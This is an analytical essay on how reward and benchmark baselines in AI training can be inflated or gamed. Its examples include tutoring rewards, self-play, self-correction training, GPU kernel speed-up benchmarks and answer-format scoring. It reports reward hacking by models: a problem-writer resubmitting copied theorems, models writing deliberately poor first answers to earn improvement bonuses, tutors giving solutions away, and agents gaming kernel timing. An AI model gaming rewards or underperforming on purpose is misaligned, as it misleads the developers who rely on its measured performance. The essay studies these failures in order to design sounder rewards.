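Protecting the starting score doesn't stop a tutor from inflating the final one. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) measure the student's success over 16 attempts before any tutoring, so their tutor can't lower the baseline either. After tutoring, the student attempts a variant of the problem it was tutored on and sees only its own side of the conversation. They hide the tutor's side so that telling the student the answer shouldn't help. The full system also penalizes tutors that make factual errors or give the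 solution away.

When the researchers removed those penalties, the tutor gave the solution away in 61% of conversations, up from 31%. The student's normalized gain barely changed, at 0.23 compared with 0.25. Giving the answer away no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. The comparison rests on one training run per version.

Their results also suggest that much of the measured gain isn't due to teaching. Two other tutors that gave the solution away in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, which Macina and colleagues attribute largely to the student's own attempts. The baseline is a student who hasn't worked on anything, while the later score comes from one who has just worked through a similar problem. A student who had tried that first problem alone would be a better comparison. The choice of baseline doesn't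 change which tutoring behaviour is rewarded most, since every tutor is measured against the same one, but it makes tutoring look more effective than it is.

The reward also counts a rise in the student's success as a normalized gain but a fall as a plain difference. For a student who starts at 0.5, a rise to 0.6 adds 0.2 and a fall to 0.4 subtracts 0.1. A tutor that raised half of such students by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1 would average a reward of +0.05, although its students' average success had not changed. This is a milder form of the clipping problem, but the tutor can't exploit it in a loop because every conversation starts with the same frozen student.

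### Task-setters whose students keep learning

Freezing the student doesn't work when the aim is to improve it. In self-play, one model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes an earlier system, SOAR, that rewards the problem-writer for the solver's measured improvement. In the paper's reimplementation, the problem-writer produces four groups of 64 problems at each step. The system trains a copy of the solver on each group and tests the copies on hard reference problems. Each group's reward is its copy's accuracy minus the current solver's accuracy.

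The problem-writer can influence later starting scores but not the current one, because the current solver already exists and all four groups share the same baseline. The system discards the trained copies after testing unless it promotes one to become the new solver, so harmful problems lower their own reward without giving the writer a weaker solver to improve next time. When the system does promote a copy, the problems that trained it affect the next baseline. A writer that planned ahead might therefore spread its best problems over several steps, like the salespeople whose good months raised their later goals, but training gives it little reason to do so because each reward covers only one step.

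SOAR's main difficulties are heavy compute use and noise. Each step of the reimplementation needed 16 short training runs and produced only two to four distinct rewards for 256 problems. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) also note in *GASP* that improvement on extremely hard problems can be a sparse or noisy signal.

CompassPlay estimates the gain without training a copy. It relies on gradients, which give the direction in which each of the solver's weights would have to move to change its error fastest. Let L(θ) be the solver's error on the reference problems with weights θ, g its gradient on a new problem, g_ref its gradient on the reference problems, and η the size of a small training step. The gain from training on the new problem is

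L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η(g · g_ref).

The dot product g · g_ref is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. CompassPlay divides it by both lengths and uses the result as the writer's reward. This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. The writer therefore gets a higher reward for problems that would change the solver in a direction closer to the one that training on the reference problems would.

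L(θ) drops out of the approximation, so the reward no longer contains a starting score that could be lowered. The reward still depends on the solver's current weights, through both gradients. A solver that does badly will often have longer gradients, which could raise the writer's reward under the plain dot product. Using the cosine instead removes the effect of gradient length. The cosine also did better than the dot product in a single pair of runs, with 58.3% against 56.0% on coding and 48.1% against 45.2% on mathematics.

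For theorem proving, the writer and the solver are separate models, so the writer can affect the solver only through the problems it sets. For coding, one model plays both roles. The writer earns a cosine reward only for problems that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, so that model could make an easy problem eligible by sometimes failing it.

GASP, which also uses one model for both roles, would reward this more directly. For one kind of problem, the writer earns the maximum reward of 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and −0.5 when it succeeds 90% of the time. But both systems also reward the same weights for solving problems correctly, which counteracts this incentive. The results don't suggest that the solvers learned to fail. CompassPlay's coding accuracy rose from 46.6% to 58.4%, and Jana and colleagues also report better coding results than before self-play.

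CompassPlay's writer gamed its reward through the reference problems. In theorem proving, the system gave the writer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The writer could match that gradient most easily by resubmitting the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor that falls to zero for an exact copy, and the rate of close copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

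With that fix, the system solved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems by iteration 150, compared with 2,010 under a reward based on difficulty alone. It reached the difficulty reward's final total in 40% less computing time, though each method was run only once. The coding experiments needed no novelty factor because the writer had no access to the 32 reference mathematics problems.

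## Rewarding a model for improving on its own first answer

A model that corrects its own work writes both the first answer and the revised one. If it is rewarded for the difference in score between them, it can lower the baseline directly by writing a worse first answer. A tutor model can't do this with a frozen student, because it can't change the student's starting score.

In two-turn self-correction training, a model answers a question, gets a second prompt asking it to revise, and answers again. A program gives the first answer a score r₁ and the second a score r₂. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A model trying to find the remainder when 192 is divided by 7 first answered 1. The second prompt said only that there might be an error, and the model then worked in smaller steps and got the correct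 answer, 3.

Models were bad at correcting their own answers before they were trained to do it. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt and only 41.4% at the second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to write its best first answer and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real correction does, so the reward didn't favor learning to correct.

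SCoRe adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the model's second attempt, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second attempts and α = 10. Each answer scores 0 or 1, so the bonus is 10 for correcting a wrong answer, −10 for spoiling a right one, and 0 if the score doesn't change.

### Whether SCoRe's bonus reaches the first answer

If both attempts were credited with the total reward, the bonus would encourage the model to get its first answer wrong. The total is r₁ + r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁), or 11r₂ − 9r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second answers, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11, compared with 2 for two right answers.

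SCoRe's bonus for improvement never directly rewards a bad first answer, because it is credited only to the second answer. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues explain that they used only the immediate reward at each attempt. Training therefore adjusts the first answer's tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) according to r₁, and the second answer's tokens according to r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁).

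SCoRe's apparent reward for improvement works much like a large reward for the level of the second answer. By the time the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed, so −10r₁ is the same for every second answer it could write. Like the group average in GRPO, this term doesn't change the average direction of training. The remaining term is 11r₂, so on average the bonus gives the second answer's score eleven times its usual weight.

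The same weights produce both answers, so heavy training on the second could still damage the first. That didn't happen in mathematics, where SCoRe's first answers were right 60.0% of the time and its second answers 64.4%. Without the bonus, first answers were also right 60.0% of the time, but second answers were right 62.6% of the time, which is nine fewer problems in a test of 500. On a coding test, SCoRe's first answers were slightly worse than the untrained model's (52.4% against 53.7%, about two problems), while its second answers were much better (64.6% against 56.7%).

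Kumar and colleagues also tested a version, with α = 1, that added 80% of the second attempt's reward to the first answer's reward. The first answer's total was then r₁ + 0.8(2r₂ − r₁), or 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂. This still rewarded a right first answer, and the model went back to not correcting itself. With α = 10, the total would have been −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, which rewards wrong first answers.

SCoRe protects the first answer from the bonus by crediting each attempt separately. Its strong penalty on changes to the first answer can't do this, because it applies only in an earlier stage, which rewards only the second answer. The penalty grows as the probabilities of the model's first answers move away from the original model's, so it discourages better first answers as well as worse ones. For mathematics it is 10 times as strong as the ordinary penalty for drifting from the original model, and for code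 it is 25 times as strong. Kumar and colleagues wanted it to break the model's habit of tying its second answer to its first. They drop it when the bonus starts, leaving only the weak ordinary penalty.

### A bonus that lowered the first answer

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to write Python code that redraws a chart from a picture. The system runs the model's first attempt and shows it the resulting chart, or the error message if the code crashed. The model then revises its code. A set of rules scores each chart from 0 to 100 on its type, layout, text and colors.

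They compared seven ways of training. In the simplest, the reward was the second turn's score, and both turns shared the credit. In another, the model earned a bonus of 0.1 (a perfect chart earns about 1) whenever the second turn scored higher than the first by any amount.

| Training | First-turn code that runs (%) | First score | Final score | Rise | Rise on charts drawn both times | Second turn repeats first (%) |
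|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns, no bonus | 91.8 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 46.9 |
| Both turns, bonus | 64.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 17.6 | 10.11 | 0.3 |
| Both turns, bonus, first score at half weight | 96.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 55.6 |
| Half shared first turn, half single answers | 94.5 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 63.0 |
| Shared first turn | 91.7 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 0.72 | 16.8 |
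| Shared first turn, then both turns | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 21.6 |
| Shared first turn, then both turns with bonus and half weight | 96.5 | 83.7 | 83.5 | −0.2 | −0.03 | 81.1 |

The bonus raised the measured improvement from 2.1 points to 17.6, but the final score rose by only 0.4. Nearly all the extra improvement came from worse first answers. More than a third of the first-turn programs failed to run. Even when both turns produced a chart, the second scored 10 points higher, so the first-turn programs that did run also drew worse charts.

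The model's first answers scored 75.2 before reinforcement learning began. Training with the bonus lowered that score by 8.5 points, while the same training without the bonus raised it by 6.6.

The model wasn't penalized for a bad first answer, because the first score wasn't part of the reward. With the bonus, the second answer scored higher than the first on 87.5% of charts, compared with 3.4% without it. If those rates also held in training, the model earned about 0.08 more reward per chart. To earn that much without gaming the bonus, it would have had to raise its final score by roughly 8 points.

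Tang and colleagues describe the model as "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". They infer the intention from the scores, but training could produce the same scores without the model planning it. Although they give only one result for each method, on one benchmark, chance is unlikely to explain the low first-turn score, because the other six methods all scored between 79.8 and 85.0 on the first turn.

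A similar drop occurred in a system that writes database queries. In *Progress-SQL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model revise a query up to three times, with feedback on which parts differed from the correct query. The reward includes how much closer the last version is to the correct query than the first. It also includes a bonus of 2 points for a query that returns the right result, which halves with each extra turn the model needs.

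When Zhang and colleagues removed the halving, the model's accuracy with a single attempt and no feedback fell from 64.3% to 47.5% on one benchmark and from 87.1% to 61.3% on another. The untrained model had scored 52.3% and 79.7%, so here too training made first attempts worse.

Suppose a model's first query has a similarity of 0.4 and its second is perfect. Without halving, the model earns 2 for the right result and 0.6 for the improvement, a total of 2.6. If its first query had been right, it would have earned 1.75, because the formula subtracts 0.25 whenever the query doesn't improve. With halving, the late success earns 1.6, less than the 1.75 for an immediate one. A late success can still earn more if the first query runs but has a similarity below 0.25.

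This result is weaker evidence against improvement rewards than the chart experiment, because Zhang and colleagues removed the halving but kept the reward for improvement. They attribute the drop to the model relying on feedback to repair its queries step by step. A model could learn to do that even without an improvement reward, as long as waiting didn't reduce its reward.

### How much weight the first answer needs

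The most direct test of rewarding improvement alone is in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights to write short Python programs and scored each program by the share of its tests it passed. When the reward was the second program's score minus the first's (r₂ − r₁), training often increased the difference by lowering the first score.

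Their method, CoCoS, uses the reward (r₂ − r₁) + γr₁, and both answers share the credit. The formula is easier to judge when rewritten as

r₂ − (1 − γ)r₁.

With γ = 0, the reward is the second answer's score minus the first's, r₂ − r₁. With γ = 1, it is the second score alone, and the models in this experiment didn't learn to correct themselves. Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5, which gives r₂ − 0.5r₁. This halves the incentive to lower the first score but doesn't remove it. A model earns 0.5 if both its programs pass every test, and 1 if the first fails every test and the second passes them all.

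Even so, the first answers didn't collapse. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first program was right 45.0% of the time and the second 54.2%. The model had started at 9.0%, although that figure is a weak basis for comparison.

A likely reason is that a better first answer also leads to a better second one. Suppose that raising r₁ by one point raises r₂ by c points on average. The reward then changes by c − (1 − γ), so a better first answer raises the reward only if c is greater than 1 − γ. Macartney's schools face a similar condition, since holding back teaching also lowers next year's score. If a model copies its first answer, c = 1, so a better first answer raises the reward when γ = 0.5 but leaves it unchanged when γ = 0. With γ = 0, any ability to fix mistakes brings c below 1, and the model can then raise its reward by giving a worse first answer.

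The trained Qwen model kept about 96% of its correct first answers and fixed about 20% of its wrong ones. The difference gives an estimate of 0.76 for c, well above 0.5. The true value is probably lower, because the model tends to get easy problems right both times.

This calculation also suggests that the protection weakens as models get better at correcting themselves. If the model fixed 60% of its wrong answers, c would be at most about 0.36, and the same reward would favor failing first. Nobody appears to have tested this. In these studies, the models whose first answers got worse had at most 7 billion weights, and stronger models may have more incentive to fail first.

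Tang and colleagues also tried keeping the 0.1 bonus and adding half the first answer's score to the reward. The first answer's score recovered from 66.7 to 85.0, the highest in the table, but the improvement from first to second answer almost vanished. The model repeated its first code on more than half of the charts.

With this weight, the model could in principle gain reward by making its first answer worse. Lowering the first score by one point would reduce the reward by 0.005 but could earn the full 0.1 for improvement, and any drop of less than 20 points could still increase the total reward. The second turn beat the first on only 2.2% of charts, so the model evidently didn't learn to do this.

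This remedy's final score of 85.5 is higher than that of the plain method or the bonus alone, so it is the best of the three for a user who just wants a good chart. It does almost nothing for a developer who wants a model that can correct itself.

Abbasloo and Cheng gave a correct first answer full weight, and their models still got better at the second step. They also rewarded the model for correctly judging whether its own counter-argument had reached the right answer. Average accuracy after the counter-argument, across nine benchmarks, rose from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma-2 9B. In a separate test against 17 challengers, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. It accepted a right challenge less often (53.3%, down from 84.1%), so its gain on this test came mainly from keeping right answers.

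### Keeping the first answer out of reach

Another approach is to prevent training from changing the first answer. SCoRe does this indirectly, through a drift penalty that discourages changes. When Cho and colleagues applied this penalty to Qwen2.5-1.5B, it grew out of control and the reward fell to zero.

Researchers suspected that small models copy their own first answers too much. Among wrong second answers, 93% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's were nearly the same as its first answer, compared with 32% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. If the two answers are nearly identical, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing, while the reward pushes the second to change.

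To test this, they taught a copy of the model to give different first and second answers, and then applied the same kind of penalty. Training no longer collapsed, and it also stayed stable when they removed the penalty from the ordinary model. Abbasloo and Cheng later ran SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and it raised accuracy after a challenge by 3.2 and 11.6 points respectively. So drift penalties probably cause collapse only in models that can't yet revise their answers.

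Tang and colleagues used a simpler method, the shared first turn. The model writes one first answer and eight different revisions of it. Training compares the revisions with each other and updates the model only on the revisions' tokens. All eight have the same r₁, so a worse first answer gives none of them an advantage, and training never rewards the first answer for the improvement that follows it. The method resembles SHERPA's frozen student, except that the model keeps learning and writing new first answers.

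With this method, the second turn improved charts by an average of 0.72 points when both turns produced a picture, compared with 0.21 for the plain method. It improved 14.4% of charts and made 8.4% worse. The first answers also got better, from 75.2 to 79.8, because the same weights generate both turns. But the final score was 82.6, the lowest in the table.

Tang and colleagues therefore trained with the shared first turn in a first stage, then trained both turns on the final score, with no bonus, in a second. This gave the highest final score, 86.0, and kept most of the model's ability to correct itself, with an average improvement of 0.55 points. The extra stage may also have meant more training, so the order of the stages may not explain the whole advantage. When they added the bonus and the half weight to the second stage, the model repeated itself on 81.1% of charts and the improvement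 disappeared.

The practical benefit of correction was modest. In a separate comparison, where the reward also included another AI model's judgement of the charts, a version trained to write only one answer scored 84.3. The self-correcting version scored 83.5 on its first answer and 84.8 on its second, so it beat the single-answer model by half a point but needed an extra turn.

Cho and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed first answer, and its results show how misleading the measured improvement can be. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, this version improved more than CoCoS but produced worse final programs. It rose 19.0 points, from 36.4% to 55.4%, while CoCoS rose 12.2 points, from 48.2% to 60.4%. On the same benchmark, the fixed version also finished behind CoCoS with the other two models, by 5.6 points for Qwen and 43 for Llama.

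### Crediting each attempt separately

A model can also learn from its first answer without getting credit for what happens later. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model gets several attempts and is told after each one whether it was right. The aim is to solve the problem within the allowed attempts, with no bonus for improvement.

Even this reward can reinforce mistakes if all attempts share the credit. When a model fails and then succeeds, training makes the wrong first answer more likely as well as the correct second one. First answers in the chart experiment also received the bonus through shared credit.

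Ildiz and colleagues compared shared credit with two ways of scoring each attempt on its own result. The naive version gives every attempt the same weight. The calibrated version, CAL-GRPO, multiplies each attempt's credit by the estimated chance that all later attempts will fail. With two attempts, if the second succeeds 40% of the time, the first has a weight of 0.6, because a correct first answer raises the chance of solving the problem from 40% to 100%.

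The weight can shrink to zero but never becomes negative. When the model is good at fixing mistakes, it earns less credit for a correct first answer, but it never earns credit for a wrong one. The CoCoS reward, by contrast, can start to favor wrong first answers as the model gets better at correcting itself.

With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, CAL-GRPO solved the most mathematics problems within two attempts because it got more of the second attempts right. The naive version got the most first answers right and needed the fewest attempts. CAL-GRPO also learned mazes faster. On an artificial path-finding task, the naive version did worse than shared credit, possibly because it penalized failed attempts that had helped the model succeed later. Ildiz and colleagues ran two of the maze experiments with five random seeds and the others once.

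The proof that CAL-GRPO trains toward the right goal assumes that the content of earlier attempts doesn't affect later ones. This assumption fits self-correction poorly, because the model is supposed to build on what it wrote before. If some wrong answers are easier to repair than others, CAL-GRPO gives the model no credit for choosing them. This makes its estimate less exact, but it also prevents the model from getting more reward by making mistakes that are easy to fix.

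## Measuring speed-up against a reference program

A model that corrects itself produces its own baseline, but when the task is to make a program faster, the evaluator usually supplies the baseline, a reference program that does the same job. The speed-up is the reference's running time divided by the new program's. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new program takes 5, the speed-up is 2×. If the reference takes 20 milliseconds, the same new program gets a speed-up of 4×. A slow reference is a low baseline, and it inflates every speed-up measured against it. The agent writing the new program can't change the reference, so the main danger is that the evaluator supplies a slow one.

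### KernelBench and its PyTorch references

Many speed-up benchmarks concern kernels, the programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). Most AI researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a software library, instead of writing their own. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models 250 PyTorch programs and asked for faster replacements. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks.

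By default, PyTorch runs each operation separately. It can also compile the program first, which lets it merge several operations into one kernel and access memory less often. Ouyang and colleagues reported results against both versions but based most of their analysis on the default. According to *KernelOPT* (2026), compiled PyTorch is on average 1.22, 1.56 and 1.43 times as fast as the default on the three levels. Measured against the default, a model that did no better than the compiler would therefore seem to have made the Level 2 programs 56% faster.

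The choice of reference program can account for all of a model's measured speed-up. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the same AI-written kernels with both standard and compiled PyTorch. On Level 1, Kimi K2's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as standard PyTorch but no faster than compiled PyTorch (1.00×). On Level 3, Claude Opus 4.5's kernels beat standard PyTorch on 82% of tasks and compiled PyTorch on 50%.

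Compiled PyTorch is sometimes slower than standard PyTorch, because it adds overhead that matters on small tasks. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 beat standard PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks and compiled PyTorch on 38%. An evaluator could avoid the problem by using whichever version is faster on each task. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they trained their own model to write kernels. A correct kernel earned 1 point, 2 if it took at least 5% less time than standard PyTorch, and 3 if it also beat compiled PyTorch by that margin. A very slow reference could add only one or two points to this reward, but it could raise a raw speed-up without limit.

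Compiling also doesn't help much when the reference does unnecessary work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, an introduction to the benchmark, describes a task that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and runs a full multiplication, when multiplying each row by one number would give the same result. Several models wrote kernels that used this shortcut and ran more than 12 times as fast as both standard and compiled PyTorch. The improvement is real, but it is measured against a program that a careful programmer would never have written.

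A single setting can have a similar effect. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices up to eight times faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch leaves them off for ordinary 32-bit numbers unless the programmer adds one line of code, and KernelBench's reference lacks that line. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added it and timed the same AI-written kernels again. On Level 2, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.67× to 0.88×. Stricter correctness tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×.

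When the researchers switched to a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's Level 2 kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's, so the model wasn't simply bad at writing kernels. Each model had only five independent tries per task and no feedback, so we can't infer much from these results about what an agent can do with more time.

### Hardware limits as a fixed anchor

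A different solution is to measure how close a kernel comes to the fastest time the hardware allows. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) does this for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The benchmark, released in March 2026, has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit.

Their software derives the limit for each problem in three steps. It runs the PyTorch program and records every operation and the size of its data. It then rewrites the operations in a common notation, from which it can count the calculations and the bytes that have to move between the chip and its memory. Finally, it divides both counts by the GPU's peak rates and takes the longer time:

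T_SOL = max(calculations / peak calculations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second).

A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the longer of the two times sets the limit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example for an older GPU, the H100. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion calculations and moves about 96 megabytes of data. At peak rates, the calculations take 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer takes 0.029 milliseconds, so a kernel that does all the work needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.

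The limit doesn't depend on how well anyone wrote the reference, but Lin and colleagues' software accounts only for the size of the data, so it misses shortcuts that depend on the values. The limit may also be out of reach in practice, for instance because the GPU slows down when it gets hot. If a kernel appears to beat the limit, Lin and colleagues check both the limit and the kernel for errors or cheating.

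The score combines the limit with a baseline. If T_b is the baseline's time and T_k the new kernel's, then

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

Both brackets in the denominator are distances from the limit. If a kernel matches the baseline, the two distances are equal, so the denominator is twice the numerator and the score is 0.5. A kernel at the limit has a distance of zero, so it scores 1. A very slow kernel scores close to 0.

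This score is closely related to the normalized gain. If a kernel closes a fraction f of the distance between the baseline and the limit, its score is 1/(2 − f). Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the score and f as evidence that the score works, but the formula almost guarantees a high correlation. Their comparison with ordinary speed-up is more informative. A kernel's speed-up over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with its distance from the limit, measured as a ratio. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

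### How far a slow baseline still moves the score

The hardware limit is fixed, but the score still depends on T_b. The table shows two kernels for a problem whose limit is 50 microseconds. One takes 100 microseconds and the other takes 60.

| Baseline time | Speed-up, 100 µs kernel | Score, 100 µs kernel | Speed-up, 60 µs kernel | Score, 60 µs kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µs | 1.00× | 0.50 | 1.67× | 0.83 |
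| 150 µs | 1.50× | 0.67 | 2.50× | 0.91 |
| 200 µs | 2.00× | 0.75 | 3.33× | 0.94 |
| 400 µs | 4.00× | 0.88 | 6.67× | 0.97 |

If a fair baseline would take 100 microseconds, the slower kernel is no improvement. Measured against a baseline that takes 200 microseconds, it still scores 0.75. The faster kernel's score changes less because scores can't go above 1.

Every entrant is scored against the same baseline, so a slow one doesn't change who wins on a single problem, but it can change who wins overall because the benchmark averages scores across problems. Suppose two problems both have a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100. Entrant A solves them in 60 and 100 microseconds, and entrant B in 100 and 60, so they tie. If the baseline for the first problem takes 200 microseconds instead, A averages 0.72 and B averages 0.79, although their programs are the same. The slower baseline gives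 both entrants a good score on the first problem, which shrinks A's lead there.

Lin and colleagues tried to make their baselines fast by having AI agents build them. Several agents worked separately on each PyTorch reference, and later agents could build on earlier agents' valid results. The researchers kept the fastest program for each problem. Agents sometimes interfere with the measurement, and Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for various kinds of gaming.

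The agent-built programs had a median score of 0.732 with the original PyTorch reference as the baseline. At that score, a program's distance from the limit is about 37% of the reference's. Once such a program becomes the baseline, it scores 0.5 by definition. A kernel that scores 0.80 against the new baseline would have scored about 0.92 against the old one. NVIDIA hasn't released the baseline programs and may replace them with faster ones, so scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable.

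Later agents have beaten these stronger baselines by a wide margin. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that on November 11, 2026 led all three public boards it had entered, with average scores of 0.823, 0.819 and 0.910. On the 209 problems of those boards, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. One was 1,062 times as fast, which suggests that even an optimized baseline can be poor on some problems. That kernel alone would add about 5 to an ordinary average of the 209 speed-ups. Qu and colleagues used a geometric mean, which limits the effect of such outliers, and the SOL score for each kernel is capped at 1.

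They also compared their kernels with compiled PyTorch on their own machines and found a speed-up of 11.2×, whereas the official speed-up over NVIDIA's baseline was 4.47×. They attribute the difference to the slower reference (a factor of about 2.1) and their GPUs' faster clock (about 1.2).

### Matching an expert's speed-up

It's usually impossible to calculate a hardware limit for a large software project, so Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) measure agents against human experts in *GSO*. They searched the histories of ten open-source projects for changes that had made the code much faster, and built 102 tasks from them. An agent gets the code from before the change and a test that it must make run faster. It succeeds if its version still gives correct results and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

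The slow original cancels out of this comparison:

(T_original / T_agent) / (T_original / T_expert) = T_expert / T_agent.

If the expert's version takes 20 seconds, the agent has to get below about 21 seconds, whether the original takes 100 seconds or 400. But an agent that reaches 90% of the expert's speed-up gets no credit, and the target is easy to meet if the expert made only a half-hearted effort.

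Expert targets also become easier to meet as models improve. The best model in the original GSO paper succeeded on less than 5% of tasks. When Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the public results in April 2026 for *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 41%. They also looked at ten public submissions to GSO and a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. On 384 of 450 tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the expert.

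### Do the experts' improvements hold up?

Those 450 tasks were the ones whose expert improvements had passed a retest. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' changes for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, three times on each of four types of Google cloud machine. They then checked whether each change still met its benchmark's original acceptance rule.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
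|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

The low figures for GSO and SWE-Perf have different causes. GSO generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2× on every selected test, so a task fails if one test falls short in one of twelve runs. Most of its expert changes still made the code faster every time. In SWE-Perf, the typical expert change made almost no difference, at least by the benchmark's own cautious estimate of the gain. SWE-Perf's results varied less from run to run than those of the other two benchmarks, so its measurements weren't especially noisy.

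Chen and colleagues suggest that SWE-Perf's tests are partly to blame, because programmers wrote them to check correctness, and the tests may hardly run the code the expert sped up. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because SWE-Perf accepted only changes with a measured gain above 5%.

An expert's speed-up is a useless target if the expert barely improved the program. Under a 95% rule, an agent could pass by returning the original program unchanged whenever the expert's speed-up is below about 1.05×. GSO's 1.2× requirement prevents this as long as the expert's speed-up holds on the machine that runs the test.

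### Timing the reference in advance or alongside

An evaluator can time the reference once in advance and reuse the result, or time it again next to each new program. Timing it once takes less compute, gives every entrant the same baseline and keeps the reference away from the code under test. But the speed-up will be wrong if the new program runs under different conditions from the reference.

SOL-ExecBench uses baseline times measured in advance, and its official site fixes the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz to keep conditions the same. While searching for faster kernels, Qu and colleagues compared those published times with runs on their own GPUs, whose clocks went up to about 1,965 MHz. The higher clock speeds made their kernels look about 1.19 times as fast as they would have on the official site. This didn't affect their leaderboard rankings, because the site timed the final kernels itself.

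GSO times the expert's version in the same environment as the agent's. If the machine is slow, both programs take longer and the ratio of their running times stays roughly the same. When Shetty and colleagues tried three machines of different sizes, the agents' speed-ups over the original code varied considerably, but their success rates against the expert didn't. The ratio can still change from one machine to another, since a new processor may help one program more than the other.

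Timing the reference alongside each attempt also adds random error to the measured speed-up. If the reference runs slowly during one attempt, that attempt gets a higher speed-up, and an agent that submits its best result out of many will tend to pick such attempts. The evaluator can correct for this by timing the chosen program and the reference again, several times each, and counting only the new measurements.

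## Reasoning gains measured from an under-tested base model

Researchers who train a language model to reason better, or to behave more safely, usually compare it with the same model before that training, called the base model. The base model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompt, sampling settings and answer parsing that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. If these don't suit the base model, the baseline is too low.

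Poor elicitation often lowers the trained model's score less than the base model's. Reinforcement learning rewards only the answers that the scoring program can extract, so the model learns to put them in the expected place. Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems but puts only 40 of its right answers there. Training that taught it only where to write its answers would raise its score from 40 to 60.

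### How a test misses right answers

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice science test. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version put the letter B in a box, mathematical markup that many answer-reading programs look for. Both answers were correct, but a program that reads only boxes marked the first one wrong. Over 500 questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training. On the same outputs, Lyu's own program, which also reads answers stated in the text, measured a gain of 9.8 points, and another program that reads both formats measured 1.0.

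Lyu repeated the comparison with four pairs of base and trained models, each with 7 billion weights, on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics used in training. The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with publicly available answer-reading programs, nearly all of which check for a boxed answer first. It was 4.0 points with Lyu's program, so 82% of the reported gain came from the answer format. When other language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. But format explained almost none of the gain on free-form mathematics problems, where base models already boxed their answers, or in a pair of larger models with 32 billion weights.

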